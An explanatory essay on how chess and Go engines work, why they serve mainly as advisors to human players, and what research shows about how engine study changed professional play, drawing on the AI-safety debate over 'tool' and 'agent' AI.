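# Why superhuman chess and Go engines stayed advisors instead of autonomous players

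## What engines can do, and the difference between advising and playing

Chess and Go engines are programs that compute the best move in a position. The best known are Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero for chess and KataGo for Go. All three are free, run on consumer computers, and play better than the human world champions. Professionals use engines to prepare for games, broadcasters show engine evaluations on screen, and tournament organizers use engines to catch cheats. Engines also play whole games unaided, in their own leagues and as practice opponents. Yet people still play the tournaments that award the titles and draw most of the audience, and both communities use engines mainly as advisors. The reasons for this also bear on how much demand there will be for AI systems that act on their own.

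### Search and evaluation

An engine can rarely calculate to the end of the game. A typical chess position allows about thirty legal moves, so the next four moves by each side can be played in about 30⁸, or 650 billion, ways. The engine instead follows some of these continuations to a limited depth, assigns a number called an evaluation to the position at the end of each, and works backward from those evaluations to choose a move. Chess engines express the evaluation in pawns or hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), so +1.00 means White has an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Go engines express it as a probability of winning or an expected margin in points.

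Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B, and the program works backward from the positions they lead to. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +0.5 and +0.2 for White. Black will choose the reply that is better for Black, so A is worth +0.2. After B, the first reply the program examines leads to −0.3. The program can now drop B without examining any other reply, because Black already has an answer that leaves White worse off than A would. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning, and Stockfish uses a refined version at every level of the search. The user can ask Stockfish for a single best move or for a ranked list, with a score and an expected continuation for each entry.

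Older and newer engines differ mainly in where their evaluation comes from. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, a sociological study of professional chess, describes how masters and programmers wrote the older engines together. The masters explained what the pieces were worth, which pawn structures were sound and which attacking plans tended to work, and the programmers turned this into explicit rules. The engines also relied on speed. According to Anicker, a grandmaster may calculate about a hundred positions on a turn, while a machine calculates more than ten million. The method was limited because masters cannot put everything they know into words, and a programmer can do little with a judgment that nobody can explain. Anicker quotes a commentator at the 2024 world championship who found certain weaknesses on the dark squares "quite ugly" but could not say why.

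With self-play, an engine can learn to evaluate positions without a human explaining how. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules of chess. It began by playing random moves against itself, and after each batch of games the training process adjusted its neural network so that its evaluations matched the results more closely. Over millions of games, this produced an evaluation that no human had written. AlphaZero also searched differently, using Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the tree of continuations one line at a time and returns most often to the moves that have scored well so far. Leela Chess Zero is a public engine built on the same design.

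A large network judges a position better than hand-written rules do, but it takes longer. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, written when both kinds of engine were competing for first place, gave speeds of about 40,000 positions a second for Leela, which used a large network, and about 100 million for Stockfish, which used hand-written rules. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers compromised by adding a small network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor, an idea from programmers of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions searched to moderate depth, so in effect it learned to estimate quickly what a search would take longer to find. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, and although the search ran at about half its former speed, the new version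 won ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation entirely in version 16.1.

A programmer could at least read a hand-written evaluation term by term, but a neural network returns only a number and a line of moves, so the person it advises has to work out the reasons.

### How the machines overtook the players

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to an improved version 3½–2½ in May 1997. Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer that searched 200 million positions a second. Kasparov suspected a strong human player had intervened in the second game of the 1997 match. IBM denied it, refused a rematch and dismantled the machine. Anicker observes that the suspicion was at least plausible at the time. Deep Blue calculated better than any human but judged quiet positions worse,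 so a human helper could have improved its play.

The contest stayed close for some years afterward. Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, who succeeded him as champion, drew three matches in 2002 and 2003 against programs running on commercially available computers. The last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions came on November 21, 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov, a former champion of the international federation FIDE, beat the program Fritz. A year later, in Bonn, Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz without winning a game, even though the organizers had given him a copy of the program to practice against and let him see its stored opening moves during each game for as long as it was following them. In the second game he overlooked a checkmate in one move. In 2009 an engine running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while searching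 fewer than 20,000 positions a second. It could win at about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed because its software was much more selective about which moves to examine.

Engines took longer to beat the best humans at Go than at chess because nobody had written a good evaluation function for Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then from self-play. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in May 2017. When DeepMind turned to chess later that year, it tested AlphaZero against another engine, Stockfish 8, rather than a human. After nine hours of training, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a hundred-game match.

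### How large the gap is

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts a score. If a player rated R₁ meets an opponent rated R₂, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a deficit of 400 points gives 1/11, or about 0.09.

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached. Stockfish had a rating of about 3650 in November 2026 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which volunteers compile by playing engines against one another. Under the Elo formula, that 768-point difference gives Carlsen an expected score of about 1.2 percent, or roughly two draws and ninety-eight losses in a hundred games.

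That calculation is flawed, however, because human and engine ratings are on separate scales. The formula uses only differences, so adding 500 points to every engine on a list would change no prediction about games between engines. Only games between humans and engines could tie the two scales together, and FIDE does not rate such games. The overall level of an engine list is therefore largely a convention chosen by the people who run it. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Chess960, in which the starting position is shuffled, and at 3829 in Chess324, another shuffled variant. The two ratings differ by 264 points, though their stated margins of error are only 9 and 5 points. The first would predict that Carlsen, at 2882, scores about one point in a thousand games against Stockfish, and the second about four. Stefan Pohl Computer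 Chess (2026) makes this convention explicit by calling its ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, and fixing its scale by assigning one version of Stockfish the value 3854.

Handicap matches measure the gap more directly, though there are few of them. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played two games with the white pieces and an extra pawn against Stockfish, which had no opening library or endgame tables, and lost 1½–½. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon took an extra knight against the engine Komodo and won 5–1. Together the matches suggest that the gap is worth more than a pawn and less than a knight, but this is only a rough estimate because the players, engines and time limits differed. The expected score of about 1 percent is best read as an extrapolation whose exact value nobody can check, though nobody disputes that the engines are stronger.

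### Displaying a move and playing it

An engine that strong can serve a person in two ways, usually called "tool" and "agent". The terms come from a debate about AI safety. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of superhuman AI, had neglected the difference between them. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given the data D. A tool then shows the user the calculation, including the recommended action, its likely results and other actions that scored well, whereas an agent executes A. In chess, D is the position, P is the evaluation and A is the move.

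Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for a driver to take or ignore. He also named Rybka, a chess engine that had led the rating lists a few years earlier. He added that some tools can switch into an "agent mode", as IBM's question-answering system Watson did when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Rybka had done the same in 2007 and 2008, when it played handicap matches against grandmasters. "Tool" and "agent" thus describe two uses of the same program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that he would call such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". The name is clumsy, but it makes clear that a tool of this kind does all the planning that an agent does.

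Here, an advisor is an AI that recommends while a person chooses and carries out the action. An autonomous player, called an agent in other work, chooses and carries out the action without a person approving each step. Delegation means handing both the choice and the action to the AI. A player is still autonomous if a person physically makes the moves it chooses. For example, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Aja Huang of DeepMind placed its stones on the board but had no say in where they went.

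A chess engine can switch between advising and playing with very little change, because it runs the same search in both roles. Most engines communicate with other software through the Universal Chess Interface, a standard from 2000. The surrounding program sends a position, and the engine returns a stream of scores and continuations while it searches, then a single best move. An analysis program displays this output for someone to study. A playing program makes the best move on the board and waits for the opponent's reply.

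The influential essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* starts from Karnofsky's distinction and predicts that users will take this step whenever they can, because agents will beat tools in the market. Waiting for a person to approve every action limits the gain from a faster machine. If human review takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the pace. The essay adds that an agent is always at least as capable as a tool, because it can limit itself to communicating. Above all, it argues that people want results, and advice is a substitute for them. It predicts that users will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, though it grants that regulation, unusual circumstances and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

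Chess and Go seem like games where that prediction should hold, because the engine plays far better than the person it advises. A player who studies its recommendations at home and then plays from memory loses most of the engine's strength. Programs that would beat the titleholder have been available to buy or download for free since the mid-2000s in chess, and for most of the past decade in Go. An engine needs no new algorithm, further training or better hardware to play instead of advise, and engines have played where people wanted them to. Still, humans are the ones who play in the events that carry the titles and draw most of the audience.

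Engines play well enough to compete, so they must have stayed advisors because of the rules that keep them out of human tournaments, what players and spectators want from a game, or the drawbacks of letting a machine act. These explanations are hard to separate because organizers write the rules and can change them. A ban on engines explains why a person is playing in a given tournament, but to explain why organizers keep the ban, we have to look at what the people who play, watch and pay for these games use engines for.

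## Preparing for a game with an engine

Elite chess players do most of their work with engines before the game begins. A professional who knows the next opponent can look for an opening that suits the matchup, run an engine on it for hours and memorise its analysis. The rules forbid any help during the game, so the player can use the engine's advice only if they remember it and the opponent plays the moves it covers.

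The 2026 world championship cycle is a good example of this work. Javokhir Sindarov, a 20-year-old from Uzbekistan, became the challenger in April by winning the eight-player Candidates Tournament in Cyprus. Since November 24 he has been playing the titleholder, Gukesh Dommaraju of India, in Geneva. World Chess lists the match at up to fourteen classical (slow) games.

### From the opponent's games to a file

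Preparation starts with the opponent's past games. The Indian grandmaster Krishnan Sasikiran told DT Next that Gukesh should go through Sindarov's games and list the positions in which he showed "small discomforts", though he added that there are very few at this level. Players do much of this searching with software. An advertisement that ran with ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026) is for a database program that analyses playing style, searches six billion games from the free site Lichess and comes with an engine on rented cloud hardware.

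Next the player picks the openings. Sasikiran assumed that Gukesh had already settled on two or three main ones and that his seconds, assistants who are usually grandmasters, were working on them. Rustam Kasimdzhanov, head coach to the challenger Fabiano Caruana in 2018, told Hank in *Seconds in chess* (2021) that the work begins months ahead, when a group of grandmasters sits in a hotel room and asks what they can do differently this time.

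The seconds then build a file, a branching record of moves and replies. They enter a position, ask the engine for its best few moves, play one and ask again. They need only one good move per turn for their own player, but they need an answer to every reply the opponent might reasonably make. If there are three such replies at each turn, ten further moves produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, lines. Some of these reach the same positions, but there are still far too many to check or remember, so the seconds have to decide which replies to leave out.

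Faster hardware lets players and their teams search deeper, but they still have to decide what to prepare. For the 2021 world championship match, Ian Nepomniachtchi's team had access to Zhores, a supercomputer at the Skolkovo Institute in Moscow, and he lost to Magnus Carlsen 7½–3½.

The team most wants a novelty, a sound move that nobody has played before in a recorded game. Kasimdzhanov described the aim as "a position that we know, but our opponent doesn't", and said that in title matches it usually lies 15 or 20 moves deep. It can come sooner, as in the fifth round of the 2026 Candidates, when Wei Yi gave up a pawn with a new ninth move against Anish Giri. He soon won the pawn back and drew. The commentator Peter Svidler called it "somewhat of a gamble", according to FIDE's *Sindarov Shines, Caruana Keeps Pace; Drama Builds in Women’s Candidates* (2026).

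The player then has to learn the file. In FIDE's interview *Javokhir Sindarov*, the challenger said his team did nearly all its opening work before the Candidates, and that during the event he mainly reread his files so he wouldn't forget them. He also said the team had been lucky to guess what Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura would play. In a title match, the work continues between games, because each game reveals part of a player's preparation and the opponent's seconds can spend the night looking for a weakness in it.

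When this preparation succeeds, the player gets a comfortable position and saves time. In a podcast after the Candidates, summarised by ChessBase (2026), Caruana said Sindarov seemed ready for almost every important variation, even rare ones, and often came out of the opening well ahead on the clock.

### Why players pass over the engine's first choice

An engine scores a move by the position after the opponent's best reply. Suppose that after one move the opponent has ten replies, of which nine lose and one keeps the game level, while after another move all ten keep it level. The engine scores both moves 0.00. Against a person with a clock running, the first is clearly the better try, provided the player making it isn't running similar risks.

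Peter Doggers, who wrote the history *The Chess Revolution*, told Bloomberg, in remarks that TechSpot reprinted, that about five years earlier players had given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening and were trying to surprise their opponents instead. At the 2024 Candidates, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and most heavily studied openings, with a move that engines had long rated inferior. The commentator Peter Leko, a former title challenger, had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to think for himself from then on and lost.

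Caruana did something similar in 2026. Against Matthias Bluebaum's Petroff Defence, a solid opening in which engines find little advantage for White, he chose a sideline on move four. Svidler thought this showed how few ideas remain in the main line, and that Caruana just wanted a position Bluebaum had not examined closely. Bluebaum said after losing that he "didn't really know the line".

Stories like these are easy to collect, and people tend to remember the surprises that worked. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) tested the idea on a large scale. Park took common opening positions from Lichess, kept the 1,661 that Stockfish 18 rated within 10 centipawns of equality after a deep search, and checked whether people score equally from them. A position's skew is the average difference between White's actual result and the score predicted from the players' ratings and the time limit.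 A skew of +0.05 means that White scores five more points per hundred games than predicted.

A skew in one set of games could be chance, so Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups and measured every position once in each, using only games between players in the same group. He compared positions only with others from the same opening family, so that a generally favourable opening could not produce the result. The skews in one group predicted those in the other with a slope of 0.69, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 that they carried over in full. Skews from October 2025 predicted those from June 2026 with a slope of 0.90. Most skews are small, with a median size of about 0.018, but 71 positions had a skew of at least 0.05 in the same direction in both groups. Some of these are sharp gambits, and others are quiet positions with no immediate tactics.

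Park converts the skews into rating points. For evenly matched players on Lichess, gaining 100 rating points adds about 0.1 of a point per game, so a skew of 0.05 is like a 50-point rating advantage. Differences in the engine's evaluation matter much less within this narrow range, where 8 centipawns change the expected score by about 0.004 of a point.

Those figures are enough for a small worked example. White is choosing between lines A and B against an equally strong opponent. The engine gives A +0.08 and B 0.00. White knows nothing about human results in A and has to rely on the evaluation, but B is one of the positions with a skew of 0.05 in White's favour. Leaving aside the small benefit of moving first, which both lines share, White's expected scores are

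A: 0.500 + 0.004 = 0.504

B: 0.500 + 0.050 = 0.550

The engine's second choice, B, scores 0.046 more per game than A, or roughly 46 rating points. However, the opponent may have studied B. If the probability of that is p, and study removes the skew entirely, B's expected score is 0.500 + 0.05 × (1 − p), which is higher than A's as long as p is below 92 percent. With the median skew of 0.018 instead of 0.05, the limit falls to about 78 percent.

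A grandmaster should not take these numbers literally. About three quarters of Park's data comes from blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes, and there were too few classical games to show whether the skews persist in them. Park also did not establish that the positions cause the results. People who enter a line often know it well, and the favoured side in his data moved faster than players in comparable neutral positions, as it would if it were playing from memory. The other side took 67 percent longer over its move than the favoured side, which could mean that its position was harder or that its opponent had prepared more. Both explanations lead to much the same advice about what to prepare, except that a newcomer to the line can't expect the specialists' results.

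A player also has to consider what result they need, which the engine's evaluation leaves out. When Sindarov was leading the Candidates in its second half, he was content to steer his games with White into solid lines that tend to end in draws, saving his energy for the harder games with Black. In Geneva, Gukesh needed wins because he was two points behind before game eight. He played the rare 2.b3, which "removed long theoretical debates from the table", according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 8* (2026). He later castled onto the side where his king was more exposed. Sindarov avoided the fight, headed for an equal endgame and drew.

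### When the opponent leaves the file

Nakamura's loss to Sindarov in the fifth round of the Candidates is the clearest recent case of preparation failing. Nakamura, the top seed, had White and chose a gambit that gives up two pawns for quick development. Sindarov had spent part of the rest day before the game checking the same gambit. He said that in it "you can lose immediately if you forget one of your lines". Both men played the opening moves almost instantly. Sindarov castled on move 12.

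Castling there is a natural move, but the engine preferred a pawn advance, and Nakamura's seconds had not analysed castling. ChessBase (2026) reported that Nakamura thought for 67 minutes and then pushed a pawn, when a knight move was more accurate. By move 20 he was very short of time and close to lost. Firstpost's *Hikaru Nakamura loses cool on trainers after Sindarov blows him away* (2026) quotes what he said on his stream afterward: "I had a file and it didn't have the move castles." He put all the blame on his team. Caruana disagreed because he thought a player has to go over the lines and test them, not just click through them.

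Any modern engine would have shown Nakamura the right move in seconds. At the board, he had only the engine analysis his assistants had saved, which left out a reply that a person was likely to play but the engine ranked lower. Preparing for a human opponent requires guessing what that person will play, and a list of the engine's best moves is a poor guide to that.

Preparation can also fail when the file is complete. A player may forget a move, or remember them all and reach the end of the line without knowing why the position is good. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls the habit behind this "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top move in analysis software. Anicker quotes a commentator at the 2024 world championship who called the gap between a player's computer preparation and the player's own understanding "terrible", because the assistant is "far, far too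 strong for you". Even a correct evaluation may be of little use if it depends on a precise continuation that the player can't find alone.

Sindarov, the best-prepared player at the Candidates, used engines heavily for his openings but did much of his other work without them. In Kun.uz's *Sindarov’s coach eyes world title and 2800 rating after Candidates victory*, his coach, Roman Vidonyak, says they usually work at a physical board without computers, going through about 40,000 exercises meant "to develop the player's own thinking".

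### Shared engines, draws and Chess960

Preparation gives an advantage only over someone who has prepared less. Before engines, rival schools of players could disagree for decades about whether an opening was sound, and a team could privately judge it better than everyone else. Anicker argues that only one school is left, because every professional consults the same programs. If White's team finds an improvement, Black's team can find how to neutralize it with the same free software, and when both players remember their preparation, the game reaches an equal position around move 20. Neither player can stop preparing, because whoever did would be in Bluebaum's position.

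Many players and writers have feared that engine preparation would lead to "draw death", with nearly every elite game drawn. The 2018 title match between Carlsen and Caruana seemed to confirm this fear, because all twelve classical games were drawn. Title matches since then have included decisive classical games.

| World championship match | Classical games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
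| 2018, Carlsen–Caruana | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 2021, Carlsen–Nepomniachtchi | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| 2023, Ding–Nepomniachtchi | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| 2024, Gukesh–Ding | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| 2026, Gukesh–Sindarov, after eight games | 8 | 6 | 75% |

The first four games in Geneva were drawn. Sindarov won the fifth after Gukesh offered a queen trade that led to a lost endgame. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026) called the offer the first major mistake of the match. Sindarov also won the sixth, and after a draw in game eight he still led by two points with six games left, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 8* (2026).

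Tournaments usually produce more wins than title matches, partly because a player who only draws will not finish first. At the Tata Steel tournament in the Netherlands, one of the strongest of the year, 55 percent of the games in 2026 were draws, down from 60 percent in 2025. *Tata Steel Chess 2026* reports only 5 draws in the 15 games among the six participants rated 2750 or more. Sindarov drew 8 of his 14 games at the Candidates and won the other 6.

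TechSpot's article states that top-level draw rates have risen, but it gives no figures, and these numbers show no steady climb since 2018. They are also too few to show a decline. Long runs of draws predate strong engines. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov drew 40 of 48 games in the match they began in 1984. Engines have made it easier to reach an equal position from the opening, but whether the game then ends in a draw depends on how willing the players are to take risks. One way they do so is by turning to surprise openings.

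Organizers have tried to get more decisive games by changing the rules. At Norway Chess, a win in a classical game earns three points. After a draw, each player gets one point and the two play a fast "armageddon" game for another half point, according to *A Visual Recap of Norway Chess 2026*. In armageddon, Black has less time but wins if the game is drawn. These rules make draws less attractive, but players still prepare the same way.

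Chess960 is a chess variant that makes openings harder to prepare. Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, presented it in 1996 because he objected to memorised opening theory in general. The pawns start in their usual places, but a random draw decides the order of the pieces behind them, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, 6 squares left for the queen and 10 ways to put two knights on the remaining 5 squares. The king and rooks then fill the last three squares in the only permitted order, which gives 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 positions. A team that spent one day on each would need more than two and a half years, and organizers normally reveal the position only minutes before play.

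Carlsen is the best-known advocate of Chess960. After the 2021 match he declined to defend his title again, citing a lack of motivation, and later helped launch a series of Chess960 events under the name Freestyle Chess. Anicker also notes a commercial motive, since players make more mistakes without preparation and the organizers expect that to be more entertaining. Engines are as strong in Chess960 as in ordinary chess, and players can still train with them, but they can't rely on memorized engine moves during a game. Chess960 has so far grown alongside classical chess without replacing it, and every game of the match in Geneva starts from the traditional position.

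### Go players and KataGo

Go professionals study with KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, and with similar programs. Analysis software such as Lizzie marks the engine's candidate moves on the board and shows the probability of winning and the expected lead in points beside each. The expected lead is useful because the probability of winning stops being informative once the game is nearly decided. If a player is ten points ahead near the end, a move that keeps the whole lead and a move that gives up three points may both have a 99 percent probability of winning. The player can tell only from the expected lead that the second move is a mistake, and the same mistake would lose a closer game.

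Engine study quickly changed how Go players open. Players usually begin in the corners, often with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge. An opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point and take the corner, but the first player gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Teachers used to warn against invading early because they thought the wall was worth more than the corner. Around New Year 2017, a version of AlphaGo playing online as Master won sixty games in a row against professionals, and it invaded early. Ke Jie wrote on Weibo that after thousands of years of study humans had not touched even the edge of the truth about Go. That May he played an early 3-3 invasion in his match against AlphaGo. Within a few years the move was routine, and many of the long corner sequences in older textbooks had largely gone out of use.

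Preparing with an engine also involves memorisation. One branch of the 3-3 invasion, called the "flying dagger", leads to fighting so complicated that professionals learn the engine's answers in advance, and a single misremembered move can lose the corner. Outside such sequences, a Go player usually runs out of prepared moves sooner than a chess player, because there are hundreds of possible moves and a stone in one corner can change the best move in another.

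Go rivals also study with the same engines, but Go doesn't have chess's problem with draws. White receives compensation for moving second, usually 6½ or 7½ points, and the half point rules out a tie on score. If two players follow the same KataGo opening to an even position, one of them still has to win, so there has been less pressure to change the starting position. Since the leading professionals all have these engines, access to one doesn't give any of them an edge. Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the top-ranked player for most of this decade, has an advantage because he is better at finding the engine's moves during a game, when he can't consult it. His moves match its first choice so often that he is nicknamed "Shintelligence."

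## What engine advice did to human play

The choice between advice and delegation depends partly on how much of an engine's skill a player keeps after studying with it. Ratings can't measure this, because nobody's rating would change if engines improved every professional equally. Researchers instead use a strong engine to grade the moves people played before and after such engines became available.

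### Go professionals and the Human-AI Gap

Go is the easier game to study because superhuman advice arrived there within about two years. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, graded each move by what they called the Human-AI Gap. The engine picks its own move in the position the player faced. It then estimates the player's probability of winning, V, after its own move and after the one the player made:

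gap = V(engine's move) − V(player's move)

If the engine's move gives the player a 54 percent chance of winning and the player's own move gives 51 percent, the gap is 3 percentage points. A player who always copied the engine would have a gap of zero.

The researchers used Leela Zero, a free program built on the published design of AlphaGo's successors, to grade about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The average gap was 3.5 points and the median 1.7, so a minority of bad moves caused much of the loss. The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, although professionals could study the games DeepMind published. It fell clearly only after Leela Zero was released in October 2017. The improvement was concentrated in the first 50 moves, in games that averaged 216 moves.

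Shin and colleagues think the delay shows that people learn more from an engine's reasoning than from its moves. AlphaGo's games contained only the moves. With Leela Zero and analysis software, players could try their own idea and see the engine's reply and how much the idea lowered their chance of winning. But they could also analyze any position as often as they liked, so the comparison can't separate the value of explanations from the value of having an engine at home.

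A simple before-and-after comparison could also reflect other changes in those years, so the researchers compared players who had access to the engines with South Korean professionals who were doing compulsory military service when the engines appeared. Service lasts 18 to 24 months, and the soldiers had little time to study and no powerful computer. After Leela Zero's release, the gap for players with access fell by 0.28 points more than the gap for the soldiers (standard error 0.09). Between AlphaGo's match and that release, the two groups did not differ significantly.

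This comparison is the strongest causal evidence in Go, because it covers the same years for both groups. The soldiers also missed practice and tournaments, which might have held them back with or without engines. A check of players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match, found no significant effect of service on move quality, but it used only 1,343 monthly observations and could have missed a modest effect.

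*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found much the same pattern in 749,190 moves by professional players. Players made fewer and smaller errors, and improved most early in the game. The gains were larger for younger players and for players in countries with more exposure to AI.

### Memory or understanding

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professional Go players had improved just by memorising the engine's moves. It used 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. Its Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the win probability a player loses compared with playing the move chosen by KataGo, a stronger engine than Leela Zero. The index stayed almost flat for 66 years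 and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database contained, then subtracting its move number from 60. A game that departs from all known sequences at move 10 scores 50, and later departures score lower. Scores tend to fall over time because new sequences become harder to find as the record of past games grows, but they jumped after the engines arrived.

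New moves also became better. The table shows the average quality of each kind of move, in points of win probability, compared with ordinary moves before the engines. These values come from the regression by Shin and colleagues, which adjusts for the player and the move number.

| Kind of move | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before the engines, a player lost about 0.6 points by departing from known sequences of moves, compared with only about 0.1 afterward. Only one move per game counts as novel, so in a game with 60 graded moves, this change accounts for about 3 percent of the total improvement. New moves may also have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players handled better, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the higher quality at all.

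The main test of memorisation excludes every human move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 percent of the total. The remaining 60 percent still improved by a similar amount, which would not be expected if players had only been reciting the engine's choices. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99 percent of games have left every known sequence by move 21, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the engine's line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

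Memorization could still explain part of the improvement in these tests. Professionals studied with several programs, and a move learned from one of them may not be KataGo's first choice. A new board position can also contain a corner sequence the player learned at home. But the results do rule out the explanation that players improved only by repeating KataGo's top moves. Professionals probably also learned which kinds of moves to avoid, and could apply this in positions they had not studied.

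### More complicated games, and more similar ones

Engines may also have changed the kind of game professionals play. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the separate fights on a board depend on one another. They added a stone at a random point and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed. After many repetitions, they linked the groups and contested areas whose forecasts shifted together. Their score, called tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. It is high when many parts of the board are linked, so that one move can affect several fights.

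Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its pre-2008 level. In balanced positions, human error rates still rise through the middle of the game as fights accumulate, while engines' error rates stay low. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people have learned to play more complex positions but still handle them less well than engines do.

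AlphaGo can't have started the rise, which began eight years before its match with Lee. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but these were much weaker than professionals, who could learn little from them. Some of the change was probably already under way for other reasons, and the engines then sped it up.

Professional games have also become more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied matches from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI advanced knowledge of the game while reducing diversity. Novelty can rise while diversity falls, because novelty is measured against past games and diversity against other games of the same period. If everyone replaces the old openings with ideas from the same engine, their games will differ from those of 2010 but resemble one another.

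### Slow gains in chess

Chess players improved over the same decades as chess engines. In *Computers and chess masters* (2024), Bilalić, Graf and Vaci used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves from slow tournament games played between 1985 and 2021. They followed the top 20 players of each year, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. Their main measure, accuracy, rates how close a player's moves come to the engine's and gives little weight to mistakes made when the game is already decided.

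The accuracy of the top 20 players improved gradually. Their yearly accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the rating of the best engine available to them, but this is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rose steadily over those decades would correlate. The share of their moves that matched Stockfish's choice rose by only about 2 percentage points between the mid-1990s and 2010, while engines went from weaker than the best players to clearly stronger.

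Even that gain may partly reflect memorization. Bilalić and colleagues leave out the first ten moves of each game as known theory, but elite preparation often runs to move 15 or 20. If a player recalls engine analysis on move 16, the study counts it as an accurate decision.

The other two groups each improved abruptly once, the over-65s in the mid-2010s and the juniors around 1999. The jump among the over-65s may only reflect better data, because the sample contains few of their moves from the early years. The juniors were growing up as home computers became able to run strong engines and the internet gave them access to game databases and opponents. The record for youngest grandmaster, the highest title in chess, followed a similar pattern. Bobby Fischer set it at 15 years and 6 months in 1958, and it stood for 33 years until Judit Polgár beat it by two months. By 2002 it had fallen to 12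 years and 7 months, and Abhimanyu Mishra lowered it to 12 years and 4 months in 2021. Because engines and the internet arrived together, neither the juniors' jump nor the record can show how much of the progress came from each.

The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no visible effect on the accuracy of the top 20 chess players. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, a conference abstract based on 2.8 million decisions, reported that these engines improved play substantially, so the result seems to depend on the sample and the method. In Go, by contrast, the measure used by Choi and colleagues rose by about two percentage points within two years. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that Go players had more to learn. The best Go programs before AlphaGo were far weaker than professionals, while chess players had been studying with superhuman engines since the mid-2000s.

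Accuracy also doesn't always reflect changes in style. According to Anicker, grandmasters quickly copied AlphaZero in pushing pawns at the edge of the board, which they had previously considered slow. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" and went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020, with 42 wins and 83 draws. His accuracy in those years was high but below his peak in 2012 and 2013.

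In 2020 and 2021, the accuracy of top players and juniors fell, just as neural engines became widely available. Bilalić and colleagues point to faster time limits and to the pandemic, when players competed online from home. Anicker thinks players were deliberately deviating from the engine's best lines to confuse their opponents. That would lower accuracy even if players were making better practical choices. Players were also turning to surprise openings around that time, which fits this explanation.

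The data fit Anicker's explanation only partly. A good surprise move usually worsens a position by a small fraction of a pawn, but the juniors also made more errors of half a pawn or more. Unfamiliar positions might cause such errors later in the game, but so might tiredness or a shorter time limit. If surprise moves were responsible, the loss of accuracy should begin in the opening, whereas the pandemic would have affected the whole game. The yearly averages can't distinguish between these explanations. The statistical test for abrupt changes also did not detect the fall in accuracy, so it may be partly chance.

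### Engines as practice opponents

Players also learn by playing against engines. In a practice game the engine is an autonomous player, but nobody's title or rating depends on the result.

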